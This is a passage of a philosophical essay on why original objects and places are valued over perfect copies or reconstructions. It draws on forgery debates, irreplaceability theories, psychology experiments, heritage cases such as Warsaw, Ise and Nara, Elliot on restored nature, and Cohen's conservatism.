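Suppose a museum owns a small painting by Johannes Vermeer, and a machine makes a copy that matches it in every internal feature, down to the cracks in the paint. Visitors enjoy the copy just as much, and students can learn as much from it about Vermeer's pigments and brushwork. The copy serves every purpose the original does. So if a leaking roof ruined the original, functional recovery would transfer all of its value to the copy, and the staff would have no reason to regret losing the original.

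The original does have one use that the copy lacks, since it can be sold for a great deal of money. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, asks why people pay so much for originals when anyone can download or 3D-print an identical copy. She compares the art market with the market in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership), because both depend on a sharp division between original and copy. But an original is a good investment only if other buyers prefer originals, or expect others to, so its investment value doesn't ultimately explain the preference. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, makes the same point about the value that society places on originals. A high price is also poor evidence of final value. People accept banknotes because others will accept them, even if nobody treasures the banknotes themselves.

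### Lessing and Goodman on forgery

Philosophers mostly came to this question through forgery. In 1937 *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer, and it lost most of its value when Han van Meegeren turned out to have painted it, though the canvas had not changed. Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that nothing was wrong with it aesthetically. If it was beautiful before the exposure, it was just as beautiful afterwards. It lacked originality, which Lessing understood as achievement in the history of art. Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting, and Van Meegeren adopted it three centuries later.

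In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman thought that two pictures could differ aesthetically even if a viewer cannot now tell them apart. Knowing that one is the original and the other a forgery gives her evidence that she could learn to see a difference. It also affects how she should look at them now, because this looking trains her to see finer differences later.

Neither Goodman nor Lessing gives the museum a good reason to prefer the original to the copy. Goodman relied on the fact that nobody can be sure two pictures will still look alike to a better-trained eye, but we have stipulated that there is no difference to find. He could rightly object that no real museum would ever know this, but that is only a reason to worry about undetected flaws in the copy, not to prefer the original to a flawless copy. Lessing's difference remains, because the machine achieved nothing in the history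 of art. But Vermeer's achievement would still have happened if the original burned tomorrow, and the copy displays it equally well. So Lessing can explain why Vermeer deserves the credit, but not why anyone should mind which canvas survives.

### Properties that nothing new can have

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, imagines that a demon reduces the Sistine Chapel to rubble, and the best living architects and artists then build a new chapel full of even more impressive work. The world now contains at least as much value as before, yet people still have reason to mourn the old chapel. Bradford explains this in terms of *good-making properties*, the properties that make a thing good. Most of these properties can occur again in new things. A dessert tomorrow can be as pleasant as the one somebody skips today, so it makes up for the loss. But although several objects have the property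 *painted by Michelangelo*, no other object can now acquire it. Bradford calls such a property *unreinstantiable*, and proposes that a thing's value is irreplaceable when it depends on properties of this kind.

The proposal doesn't make everything irreplaceable. A dirty penny has a path through space and time that no other coin will share, but nobody thinks the penny is good because of its path. The museum's copy also has properties that no other object can have, such as being the first picture that the machine made. But it lacks the property of having been painted by Vermeer, which no improvement to the machine would give it.

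Bradford then revises the proposal to meet two objections. One is that it needs an absurdly long list of basic goods, with separate entries for having belonged to Fred Astaire, coming from the Titanic and so on. She replies that the good-making properties are more general, such as being antique or manifesting great talent, and that the unreinstantiable element is the more specific fact that gives a thing the general property. For example, a chair may be antique because it dates from the seventeenth century. Many things can have the good-making property of being antique, but nobody can now make a seventeenth-century chair.

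The other objection is that all value would be irreplaceable, because some unrepeatable detail contributes to every good thing. A sunset, for example, owes its colours partly to particular specks of dirt in the clouds, each with its own history. Bradford answers that unreinstantiable properties count only when they are central to explaining the good-making property. Other specks would have made the sunset just as beautiful. But an early nineteenth-century chair made by the Shakers, an American religious community, gets its patina from dirt that settled on it over two centuries of household use. If dirt that looked the same had arrived last year, the patina would be fake. Likewise, the dust in the cracks of the museum's copy has the same composition and position as the original's, but it didn't build up over three and a half centuries.

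The answer to the first objection creates a problem. If a chair is good because it is antique, another antique chair is good for the same reason, and a chair made today will be too if it lasts long enough. The museum's copy will also be antique one day. If only the general property mattered, other things that had it could replace the same kind of value that was lost with the original, as well as the same amount. Bradford can avoid this by insisting that the specific fact and the general property both matter, and her definition does mention both. But then someone who wants to find the original again needs the specific fact about Vermeer, because the general property won't identify it.

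Shelly Kagan and others have suggested that rarity or uniqueness can add to a thing's final value, which could explain why the original painting is precious. Bradford argues against this in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*. If uniqueness added value, people would have some reason to bring it about. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, and destroying 649 of them would make the last one unique. This would be very wrong, but Bradford also holds that the resulting uniqueness gives us no reason to do it, not even a weak one. The suggestion also implies that the copying machine reduced the original's value merely by copying it, since there is now something else like it. On Bradford's view the original loses nothing, because the world contains as many Vermeers as before.

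Yet people would do much more to protect the last Stradivarius than one of 650. Bradford explains this by distinguishing the *amount* of a thing's irreplaceable value from its *degree*. A painting by Monet has a greater amount than one by the popular painter Thomas Kinkade, though neither is replaceable. The degree rises as fewer things share the relevant property, which strengthens the reasons to protect each of them. She suggests a curve resembling y = 1/x, where x is the number of things that remain. On that curve, losing one violin out of 650 strengthens the reasons to protect each of the others by about 0.15 per cent, whereas losing one out of two doubles the strength of the reasons to protect the last.

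Degree cannot be an extra amount of value added to the total, because if each of x violins has degree 1/x, the degrees sum to 1 however many violins burn. This fits Bradford's claim that rarity gives people stronger reasons to protect what is left but no reason to make anything rarer. She also thinks these reasons have limits, so nobody has to live on gruel for life to save a mediocre Kinkade painting.

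### One Hendrix guitar for another

Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, agrees that objects can be valuable because of their histories, but denies that this makes them irreplaceable. He defines an object as meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if nothing that might plausibly take its place would be valuable in the same way. He borrows an example from Christopher Grau about Jimi Hendrix's guitars. Someone who values a guitar because Hendrix played it would have no reason to refuse to swap it for another guitar Hendrix played, since that one is valuable in the same way. Someone else may value a guitar because Hendrix played it at Woodstock, the 1969 music festival. If he played only one there, nothing can replace it.

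Matthes also imagines a world where ordinary objects sometimes split in two, as cells do. Someone is admiring a grandfather's ring when it becomes two rings in her hand. Each has the whole of the original's past, which a jeweller's replica would lack. She can have no basis for valuing one above the other, so they are perfect substitutes, yet she values both for their history, just as she valued the single ring. Conversely, if only one umbrella were left in the world and nobody could make more, it would be irreplaceable but still only a tool.

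According to Matthes, an object's history is valuable because it offers a connection with the past. People cannot visit the eighteenth century, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there. He compares this to holding a rock from the moon in a future where nobody can travel there any more. Not every surviving object offers a connection worth having. A piece of lint that escaped the Great Fire of London might matter to no one. So people have to say what about an object's history makes it valuable before they can tell whether anything else could take its place.

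Matthes argues that if two Andy Warhol silkscreens from the same series are valuable in the same way, an owner who loses one should accept the other, other things being equal. Bradford agrees that this could restore the owner's collection, but points out that the replacement already existed, so the world still has one fewer Warhol than before. For Bradford, a thing's value is irreplaceable when nobody can make another thing with value of that kind, even if several such things exist, whereas for Matthes it is irreplaceable only if nothing else has value of that kind.

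| Offered in place of a lost original | Bradford | Matthes |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect copy | Lacks the property that grounded the value | Offers no connection with the same past |
| Another object with the same relevant history | Can fill the gap in a collection, but not in the world | A full replacement, if that history was all that mattered |
| A new and greater work | Can restore the amount of value, but not the kind | Valuable in a different way |

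So they agree about the museum's copy. They disagree about other originals, in large part because they use the word "irreplaceable" differently. Both can be right, because the owner and the world have lost different things. The owner wanted a Warhol from that series and has one again.

Philosophers disagree more substantially about what the value gives people reason to do. Bradford thinks irreplaceable value calls for preservation, and suggests this is partly because nobody can promote it by making more. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that reasons to preserve a thing depend on reasons to engage with it, so there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever see it. Suppose the museum sealed the original in a vault that no one could ever open and hung the copy in the gallery. Bradford would presumably still see a reason to protect the original.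 Matthes would see none, because the original's value would no longer give anyone a reason to do anything, but he wouldn't have to say that the copy had taken over that value.

Matthes's approach also brings back a difficulty with functional recovery. The choice of where to stop asking decided what could replace the house key, and the choice of how finely to describe a historical object's history similarly decides what can replace that object. If the museum values its picture as a Vermeer, another Vermeer will do, but if it values the picture as the one Vermeer painted in a certain week, perhaps nothing will. The key's owner could settle the matter by thinking about what she needed, whereas the museum has to say which parts of the history matter. Matthes holds that unless the museum can justify where it draws the line, its preference is merely a bias.

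### The copying machine and the painting called *Dawn*

*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) describes two studies of whether children would accept perfect copies. Hood and Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was actually a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in replicas, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children were less willing to accept a duplicate of the toy or blanket they slept with than a duplicate of a toy they merely liked. A quarter refused to let the machine copy the special object at all, and most of the others wanted the original back. The magazine Kinfolk puts the number of children at 22, so a quarter would be five or six children if that is the right base.

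In the second study, the researchers put a metal goblet into the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was precious because it was silver or that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often thought the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy. This comparison is the more informative one because no child had slept with either goblet, and the two cases differed only in the story the children were told.

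*Developing Hierarchical Schemas and Building Schema Chains Through Practice Play Behavior* summarizes a study by Gelman and Davidson in which young children mostly chose their own toy over an identical new one. When choosing for the experimenter, they picked the new one or a different toy. They seem to have thought their old toy was special to them, but not that it was a better toy.

With adults, researchers have mostly used stories. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which participants read about an original and a duplicate. In one, which Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and half read that one artist had copied the other's picture. Everyone knew there was just one of each painting. The first group tended to give the two paintings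 similar values, while the second valued the earlier painting especially highly and the copy especially low. Since the pictures were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from what people believed about how the artists had made them.

In the last experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, and more so if the sculptor had made only one. Handwork made far less difference for the furniture. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original artwork both as the record of a unique creative performance and for its physical contact with the artist (*contagion*).

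These experiments are limited because the participants were estimating what things were worth, and someone who saw nothing special in originals might still give a high figure because she knew what collectors pay. Asking about identity avoids this problem and is closer to asking which item is the successor to another. In *Are artworks more like people than artifacts*, Newman, Bartels and Smith (2014) asked when people would regard an object as still the same one. According to the Yale Daily News, people placed artworks between generic tools and human beings. They tended to think that an artwork, like a person, cannot be recreated, because the new one would lack part of its creator's essence.

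One of their experiments was about a painting called *Dawn*. In the story, which Labroots (2014) reproduces, mould attacks the painting in a New York gallery. The gallerists hire a different artist in Chicago to make an identical copy, and the mould then destroys the original. Participants rated whether the surviving painting was *Dawn* on a scale from 0 (yes) to 100 (no). The researchers varied several details, including whether the original artist had thought of the picture as a "sell-out". Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that only one made a strong difference. People were more inclined to deny that the Chicago painting was *Dawn* if the original artist had painted *Dawn* himself. So even for artworks, people do not always rule out a copy as the successor, and their judgement depends partly on how the original was made.

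Not all later results support contagion. *The Mind in the Object* compared handmade objects with machine-made ones, and designs by people with designs by software. It found that physical touch could not explain how people value symbolic objects, and neither could scarcity, uniqueness or creative performance. It proposes instead that people value such objects as human expression in material form. These findings challenge Newman and Bloom's explanation of the preference for originals, but they don't cast doubt on the preference itself.

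### Hidden differences and contagion

This evidence shows that many people, some of them very young, care about where an object came from even when they believe that a copy matches it in every respect they could perceive. It doesn't show that they are right to care. The Bristol account notes that the same way of thinking may explain why people are reluctant to wear a murderer's old clothes, but that reluctance doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the clothes. Whether it is fitting to treasure an original depends on what the original merits, which a larger sample would not settle.

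The experiments might even count against the preference, if they show that it rests on a mistake. People may suspect a hidden difference between the original and the copy. A child may doubt that the machine has copied everything, and an adult who reads "identical" may picture something slightly worse. The University of Bristol describes a girl called Laurel who lost a toy mouse and received a knitted copy from a stranger. She was delighted with it, but she had spotted that it was different and never became as attached to it. That would be a sensible reaction to an imperfect copy, but it isn't evidence about perfect ones.

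But general distrust of the machine does not explain the children's judgments about the goblets, since they accepted the copy of the silver one as equally valuable. Children also seem to have views about what such a machine can copy. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, by Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, reports that when a live hamster appeared to be duplicated, five- and six-year-olds thought more of its physical properties than of its memories had carried over. Distrust may still partly explain their reactions to copies of bedtime toys, because a child has more to lose from an unnoticed flaw in a beloved blanket than in a toy she only likes.

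The other possibility is that people believe an object keeps some residue of its past. Hood, quoted by the University of Bristol, predicts that people would prefer the original even to a copy that matched it atom for atom, because to them "It has an essence." According to The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to ‘Art’*, Newman analysed auctions of things that belonged to John F. Kennedy and Marilyn Monroe and found that prices depended on how much people thought the celebrity had used or touched them. Buyers who think that something of Monroe rubbed off on a necklace and is still in it are wrong, and if their preference depends entirely on that belief, it should disappear when they give the belief up.

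But people can care that Vermeer's hand made these strokes, which is a fact about the past, without believing that anything of him remains in the paint. Sculptors who work by hand also usually control more of the result, so participants who preferred the handmade bronze may have been responding to authorship. And contagion cannot easily explain the covered bridges result, because in both versions of the story each painter had handled their own painting, and only the order of invention differed. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if contagion effects come from magical thinking, they don't clearly lead people to misjudge art.

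Matthes considers a more general version of this suspicion, that historical objects are merely props for thinking about the past and all the value is in the thinking. He replies that people already take the objects themselves to be valuable, but this doesn't answer someone who suspects that people are mistaken. His comparison with places is better. Someone who has read everything about Gettysburg may still want to stand on the battlefield, and we don't usually suppose that she is confused about what the ground contains. The example shows that an interest in being connected with something needn't depend on a false theory of how the connection works, though it doesn't prove that she has a good reason to go.

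Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes how the graffiti artist Banksy had a vendor sell his original canvases at a stall in New York without saying whose they were. The first sale took four hours, and the buyer bargained two of them down to $30 each. On the art market, each was worth at least $150,000. What people would pay depended on who they believed had painted the canvases, but the canvases' history did not. If a painting merits special care because of who painted it, these merited it even before passers-by knew they were Banksy's.

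### What must be in the new ontology

Suppose the museum's staff take both pictures down and lose track of which is which. The original could be on the left or on the right. An ontology that describes only the present internal features of things gives both possibilities the same description, s, so any utility function U defined on such descriptions must give them the same value, U(s). An agent with this ontology could not prefer keeping the original to keeping the copy, however carefully someone restated its preferences.

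Adding names would not help. An ontology that treats the pictures as two distinct things, P and Q, can express that there are two of them and that one might burn while the other survives. But the description would be just as good if the names were swapped, and being one particular thing rather than another gives nobody a reason to care about it. The agent also needs to represent the past, including the fact that Vermeer painted one of the pictures.

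Even a causal history is not enough if it records only that one thing depended on another. The copy looks as it does because the original does, and the original looks as it does because of what Vermeer did, so both trace back to him. But the original is the object he painted, which has lasted until now, while the copy is a new object with the same pattern. The new ontology has to distinguish lasting from being copied. An ontology that represents only patterns and the flow of information between them would give the original and the copy the same status, and a physics without individual particles might make the distinction hard to draw in terms of matter.

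An ontology can distinguish the original from its copy even if nobody can tell which is which. The museum's records may be gone for good, so that no test will ever identify the original. The staff can still believe that there is a right answer, give each picture an even chance of being the Vermeer, and look after both. They also have a reason to search the attic for an old inventory, which they would not have if their ontology gave the question no answer.

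An object's history does not always single out one successor either. We can use history to tell the original painting from the machine's copy, but not to tell apart the two rings in Matthes's world of splitting objects, because both have the same origin and have existed continuously since then. Someone who valued the old ring because it had been her grandfather's could keep either one without losing what she valued about it. If she still wanted to know which one was really his, she would be looking for a difference that isn't in the ring's history.

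## A historic place that has been rebuilt

In a Vermeer painting, the original material, the design and the object handed down by its owners are all found in the same canvas, so someone who can trace one can trace them all. In a building or a town, they are often separated. Masons replace worn stones, architects copy lost walls from drawings, and carpenters take a temple to pieces and put it up again. People who agree about all of these events can still disagree about whether the place they valued is there.

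Philosophers usually introduce the problem with the ship of Theseus. In *How to Be Authentic in the UNESCO World Heritage System*, Brumann quotes Plutarch's account of the thirty-oared ship in which Theseus returned to Athens. The Athenians preserved it by replacing each plank as it decayed, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone had kept the old planks and reassembled them. There would then be two ships, one made of the old wood and one that the Athenians had continuously maintained. A third ship, built in new timber from measured drawings, would share the original's form but not its wood or history.

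We can trace a valued thing by its *matter*, its *form*, or *practice*, meaning what people have kept doing with it and for it. All three ships have the right form, so we can't use form to identify the valued one until the other two have sunk.

### Warsaw's Old Town

During the Second World War, the Nazis deliberately destroyed about 85 per cent of Warsaw's historic centre. Poland rebuilt it between 1945 and 1966, including the churches, palaces and market square mentioned in OVPM's *Assistance program in case of emergencies* (2025). In 1978 Poland nominated the centre for the World Heritage List, which the United Nations agency UNESCO keeps under a 1972 treaty.

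*From Warsaw to Mostar* (Cameron 2008) traces the argument through the minutes. The 1977 guidelines required a cultural site to pass a test of authenticity in "design, materials, workmanship and setting". Later alterations could also count if they had artistic or historical value of their own. ICOMOS, the international council of conservation experts that advises on nominations, at first doubted that Warsaw met the test. In May 1979 it recommended listing the centre anyway, as an exceptional reconstruction that Polish patriotism had made into a symbol. The committee's executive bureau was divided and put off the decision, though nobody disputed what had burned or how old the new walls were.

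Later that year Michel Parent, a French inspector of monuments, wrote a report for the committee. He thought authenticity depends on the nature of the property, citing Japanese wooden temples and European stained glass. A town that had been entirely destroyed and rebuilt seemed to him ineligible at first sight, however good the work, but he asked whether a modern reconstruction might qualify on grounds "not of Art but of History".

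The World Heritage Committee listed Warsaw's historic centre in 1980 as a symbol of an exceptionally successful reconstruction, identical to the original and associated with events of great historical significance. ICOMOS had advised that the centre's authenticity lay in what the builders achieved between 1945 and 1966. The committee's bureau added that it would accept no more reconstructions. The revised guidelines then required reconstructions to be based on complete documentation of the original, with no guesswork, which Cameron considers technically impossible.

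These reasons give the rebuilt centre a value of its own, which depends on what Poles did after the war. They do not imply that the old town survived, so someone could accept them all and still mourn the lost houses. The *Warsaw Recommendation on Recovery and Reconstruction of Cultural Heritage*, a conference text that Poland's heritage institute, NID, published as a brochure (2022), makes a stronger claim, that the listing recognises the Polish people's determination to recover their cultural identity. A resident who walks into the market square and feels that it is back believes something stronger still, that this is the place her parents knew.

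Nobody would have rebuilt the town this way just to restore its functions, since new blocks could have provided the same homes and shops without copying the old façades. The rebuilding did serve a purpose as an act of defiance, by showing that the town could outlast its destruction. But that purpose arose only once the town had been destroyed, so the old town had never served it.

The same disagreement arose again over the Old Bridge at Mostar in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Shelling brought down the bridge in 1993, and an international team had rebuilt it by 2004. When the committee considered listing the surrounding area in 2005, the United Kingdom objected to one of the proposed grounds, arguing that the bridge and buildings were replicas and therefore not historical. ICOMOS acknowledged that much of the material was new, but found that the bridge had "a kind of truthfulness". The committee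 listed the area for its symbolic value alone.

### The shrine at Ise

The Ise Shrine in Japan has two main sanctuaries, the Inner and Outer Shrines. According to *Ise Jingu (long version)*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), builders replace both every twenty years, along with fourteen affiliated shrines, and put up each new one next to the old one. They copy the existing designs exactly, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Ise Grand Shrine*. The Encyclopedia of Shinto dates the first rebuilding ceremony to 690 for the Inner Shrine and 692 for the Outer Shrine. Japan House London's *Shikinen Sengū and the Okihiki Festival* (2026) dates the current, 63rd cycle from 2025 to 2033 and notes that it also renews over 1,500 sacred treasures and garments.

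Many people besides the carpenters take part in the work. A local newspaper, 伊勢新聞 (Ise Shimbun), reported in *第１次「陸曳」５万7900人参加 最終日も威勢良く 伊勢神宮式年遷宮* (2026) that 57,900 people hauled timber through the streets to the Outer Shrine on fifteen days that May and June. One neighbourhood pulled a five-metre cypress trunk meant for the doors of the main sanctuary.

For a while, an original and its copy stand side by side, as in the museum with two Vermeers. But at Ise, the copy becomes the shrine. Priests move the deity into the new building, and builders later dismantle the old one. Everyone knows the wood is new. A believer can say that the shrine is wherever the deity lives. An unbeliever denies that a deity lives there, but she can also call the new building the Ise Shrine because she can see that it is the one the priests and pilgrims now use.

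Brumann points out that fewer than a dozen shrines follow this practice and that books on conservation often exaggerate how widespread it is. Elsewhere, Japanese conservators replace as little wood as they can, so the practice doesn't show that people in Japan don't care about old material.

### The Nara Document

A dispute over a different Japanese site led to a new definition of authenticity. In 1993 Japan nominated the Hōryūji, a temple complex near Nara with wooden buildings from the seventh and eighth centuries. Carpenters had extensively restored them in the thirteenth, seventeenth and twentieth centuries, partly or wholly dismantling them to replace damaged pieces. Some European experts doubted that the restored buildings were authentic. They had trained under the Venice Charter of 1964, which gave priority to original material.

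ICOMOS's *The NARA document on authenticity* (1994), which forty-five experts drafted at a meeting in Nara, states that nobody can judge authenticity by fixed criteria, because judgements about value and the credibility of evidence may differ between cultures and even within a single culture. Depending on the site, the evidence may concern form and design, materials and substance, use and function, traditions and techniques, location and setting, or spirit and feeling.

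The 1977 test had already mentioned design, workmanship and setting, though in practice conservators gave most weight to material. The Nara Document gave the other aspects equal weight and added use, tradition and feeling. In 2005 the World Heritage Committee added most of the Nara list to its guidelines, along with language and management systems, but kept its warning about reconstructions.

This change in ontology involved no change in physics. Under the earlier categories, an expert looking at a new peg in an old beam saw a small loss of authenticity. Under the later ones, without learning anything more about the peg, she could also see a technique that carpenters had kept alive, and count that in the temple's favour.

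We can look at how people treated a place before the categories changed to see whether the experts discovered what people already valued or changed it. Carpenters had been taking the Hōryūji apart and reassembling it for centuries, and the temple's keepers evidently didn't think each repair made it a different temple. Parent had mentioned Japanese temples fifteen years before Nara. A Japanese participant told Brumann that the European and American experts seemed almost disappointed by how little Japanese conservation differed from their own, and that the hosts would have been content with minor amendments. For the Hōryūji, then, the new wording mostly described an attachment people already had.

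In the nineteenth century, the architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc rebuilt the half-ruined walls of the French city of Carcassonne. He believed restoration could bring a building to a complete state that had never existed before. In 1985 World Heritage officials put off listing the city because his alterations compromised its authenticity. In 1997 the committee listed it, partly because those alterations had influenced the history of conservation. Officials already understood the walls in 1985, but they were looking for a medieval fortress. By 1997 they also valued the walls as a nineteenth-century experiment.

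Brumann finds that the Nara Document had its clearest effect on European restorations of this kind, rather than on the timber and earthen buildings its drafters had in mind. He thinks it broadened the possible meanings of authenticity without settling on one. He also attributes much of the inconsistency in the committee's later decisions to lobbying, so those decisions are poor evidence of anyone's deeper values. Georgia rebuilt the half-ruined Bagrati Cathedral with reinforced concrete, and the committee ruled that this had irreversibly compromised its authenticity. But the rebuilding made the cathedral more attractive to pilgrims, so it might have become more authentic if judged by its use.

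Learning about something can also add to what a person values in it, which falls between discovery and change. The philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that as people learn the ecology of a forest, they come to value something new in it, rather than noticing a value they had overlooked. Likewise, a visitor who learns how carpenters cut a joint at the Hōryūji may come to treasure the technique while keeping her attachment to the temple.

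### Elliot on restored wilderness

Rolston's view appears in Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature*, a 1982 article that argues that even a perfect restoration would not bring back everything of value in a wild place. It discusses a mining company that wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to put them back exactly as they were. The company claims that the loss of value is only temporary. Elliot calls this claim the *restoration thesis*.

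Suppose the company keeps its promise, so that even a close inspection finds no trace of the mine. (Elliot notes that it can't quite do this, because it won't return the rutile.) If the dunes mattered only for their plants, animals and rock formations, nobody would have grounds for complaint. Elliot replies that people also value such a place for being natural, by which he means, roughly, that human activity has not modified it. Being natural depends on what he calls the place's causal continuity with the past. Restoration cannot supply that, so the rebuilt dunes would be like a replica of a lost Vermeer.

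A place's origin can also reduce its value. Elliot imagines treasuring a delicate bone carving until he learns that someone was killed to provide the bone. The carving looks the same, but it is not the kind of thing he thought it was.

He then describes John, a lover of wilderness, in three situations. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through wild country. In the second, he walks among plastic trees that he takes for real ones. In the third, he visits a living forest that he believes is ancient, though people replanted it on the site of a strip mine. Each situation is better than the one before, but even in the third John has less than he wanted. Elliot says much the same of a forest that has grown back by itself, because the devastation still broke its continuity with the earlier forest. Elliot also holds that naturalness is only one value among several, that others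 may outweigh it, and that a restored forest can still be worth a great deal.

One reply is that no wilderness remains, since even a national park exists because people decided to fence it off. Elliot answers that protecting a thing from damage differs from repairing it afterwards, and that a boundary leaves the history of what is inside intact. Cronon raises a deeper doubt in *The Trouble with Wilderness, or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature*, arguing that wilderness is a creation of particular human cultures. He adds that in an older tradition, people valued wild land only for what they might make of it. If so, people have come to see final value in wild places only fairly recently. But a recent idea can still mark a real difference. Elliot treats naturalness as a matter of degree, and some forests have been logged much less than others.

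*Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (Light 2009) accepts Elliot's division between nature and culture for the sake of argument but attacks his comparison of restoration with forgery. Light argues that a company that offers restoration as an excuse for digging resembles a forger, but people who replant a ruined valley to make up for past harm are more like the conservators of a damaged painting. Light also asks what would be wrong with tearing down a replanted forest and planting another, if neither has the value of the original. Elliot allows that a restored place can gain value with time, but Light finds it unclear whether that time starts at the damage or at the replanting.

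Light suggests judging a restored patch as part of the larger whole it belongs to, since it may now be a wildlife corridor between two protected areas. This is his best point, because whether something is a repair or a replacement depends on where we draw the thing's boundaries. The replanted valley replaces the old valley but repairs the region. Similarly, Poland repaired Warsaw by replacing most of the Old Town. Someone attached to the city and someone attached to one of its streets can therefore judge the same new walls differently without either necessarily being wrong.

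Light does not deny that history matters. Matthes quotes a passage that Light wrote with John O'Neill and Alan Holland, in which they say that human products cannot substitute for natural objects because those objects embody a particular history, not because nobody could replicate their function.

### Matter, form and practice as rival criteria

These places show how matter, form and practice can each point to a different successor.

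| Place | By matter | By form | By practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw's Old Town after 1966 | The roughly 15 per cent that survived the war | The rebuilt streets and squares | Wherever its people resumed the life of the old town |
| Ise just after the deities move | The old, empty buildings | Old and new buildings alike | The new buildings |
| A mined and restored dune | The old sand, wherever it now lies | The restored dune | Nothing, since no human practice made the dune |

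The last entry suggests that practice is too narrow. Wind, tides and roots once renewed the dune as carpenters renew the shrine at Ise, and Elliot's causal continuity requires only that such processes continue without interruption. He also need not conclude that every rebuilding at Ise is a loss. People value the shrine because generations of people made it, whereas they value a wild dune because nobody did, so a history of human making counts in favor of the shrine but against the dune.

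None of the three criteria is a purpose that the place served. The purpose of a house in the Old Town was to be lived in, not to be made of certain bricks. Its steep roof was useful for shedding rain, but someone who cared only about staying dry would have accepted a flat roof with good drains. The Nara list does include "use and function", which sounds more like functional recovery, but it includes a church's use as evidence of whether that particular building is authentic. That use is not a reason to transfer the building's value to a larger church with better heating.

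### Whether practice is a purpose under another name

Someone might still suspect that people who trace Ise's continuity through its practice are really asking what the rebuilding is for. *The Shikinen Sengu, the largest festival of Ise Grand Shrine*, from the local tourist site Ise-Kanko, describes the ceremony as passing Japan's building technology and traditional culture on to the future. If that is the point of the ceremony, the new shrine inherits the old one's value because it serves the same purpose.

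We can test this with an exchange like the one the granddaughter was offered for her ring. Suppose the government offers to found a carpentry college at Ise if the priests stop the rebuilding. Students will learn every traditional joint, put up practice buildings each year and film the results, and more of the craft will survive than under the present system. If handing on techniques were all that mattered, the priests should accept gladly. Or suppose an engineer offers a sanctuary that will shelter the deity for a thousand years. If shelter were the purpose, it would be hard to explain why anyone has replaced a sound building after twenty years. The priests could refuse both offers without being confused. If they explained that what matters is carrying on this rite at this shrine, they would only be naming the practice again, as "having the very thing her grandmother wore" only named the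 ring.

The two rules also differ in whether an object's origin matters. Under functional recovery, only what the object can do from now on counts. Two teams could build identical sanctuaries, one trained by the carpenters of the last rebuilding and chosen by the priests, the other working from a manual on another continent. Both buildings could serve the same functions equally well, but only the first would continue the practice, because of who taught its builders and who asked them to build.

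Practice is therefore a distinct criterion, though it can coincide with functional recovery when people keep up a practice only because it is useful. It is also less exact than it looks. On a strict twenty-year cycle from 690, the Inner Shrine would have reached its 66th rebuilding in 1990, but the Encyclopedia of Shinto counts the 1993 ceremony as the 61st, so the keepers must have missed or postponed several. If the shrine survived those delays, a practice can lapse and resume, and someone has to judge whether the people who resume it are continuing it or only imitating it. The same question arises about the residents who moved back into Warsaw's market square.

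## An existing college and a better one that could replace it

Most of the houses people had valued in Warsaw's Old Town were gone by the time Poland rebuilt it, but in other cases the valued thing still exists and people could give it up for something better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen belonged to All Souls, an Oxford college with old and rather insular traditions. He thought the college could be justified in refusing to replace those traditions with the practices of a modern research university, even if the result would be more valuable.

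Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them. He was a socialist. McPherson explains in *Existential Conservatism* (2019) that Cohen distinguished this "small-c" conservatism from political conservatism, which he thought conserved injustice.

The bias conflicts with the last step of functional recovery, which assigns value to a successor in proportion to how well it serves the old thing's purpose. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen says that, even supposing a thing is worth keeping only if it serves some purpose, the reason to keep it can be stronger than its service to that purpose would justify.

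### The statue, the eraser and the artificial man

Cohen's essay contains three ideas. The first is that people should value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. His example is someone who happily destroys a fine statue when that is necessary to get a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person wrongly treats the old statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value.

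Cohen's claim goes further than saying that Lincoln's pen or Princess Diana's dress has extrinsic final value. Someone can accept that a thing's history makes it valuable for its own sake, include that value in the thing's total, and still trade it for anything with a higher total. Cohen thinks there is a further reason to keep the statue as the *bearer* of value, the thing that has it, even after we have counted everything in its favour, including its age and its maker. That reason does not depend on the statue's history, so it would also apply to a statue finished this morning. Matthes quotes a footnote in which Cohen distinguishes a thing's being especially valuable because it is old from its being especially valuable because it exists.

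The second idea is that people value some things because of their own connection with them. Cohen had carried the same eraser throughout his academic career, and it had become dingy and was no longer square. He would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for another of exactly the same shape and colour. "I want my eraser, with its history," he wrote. He did not think that anyone else had reason to treasure it. By contrast, people have reason to value the statue even if they have no special connection with it.

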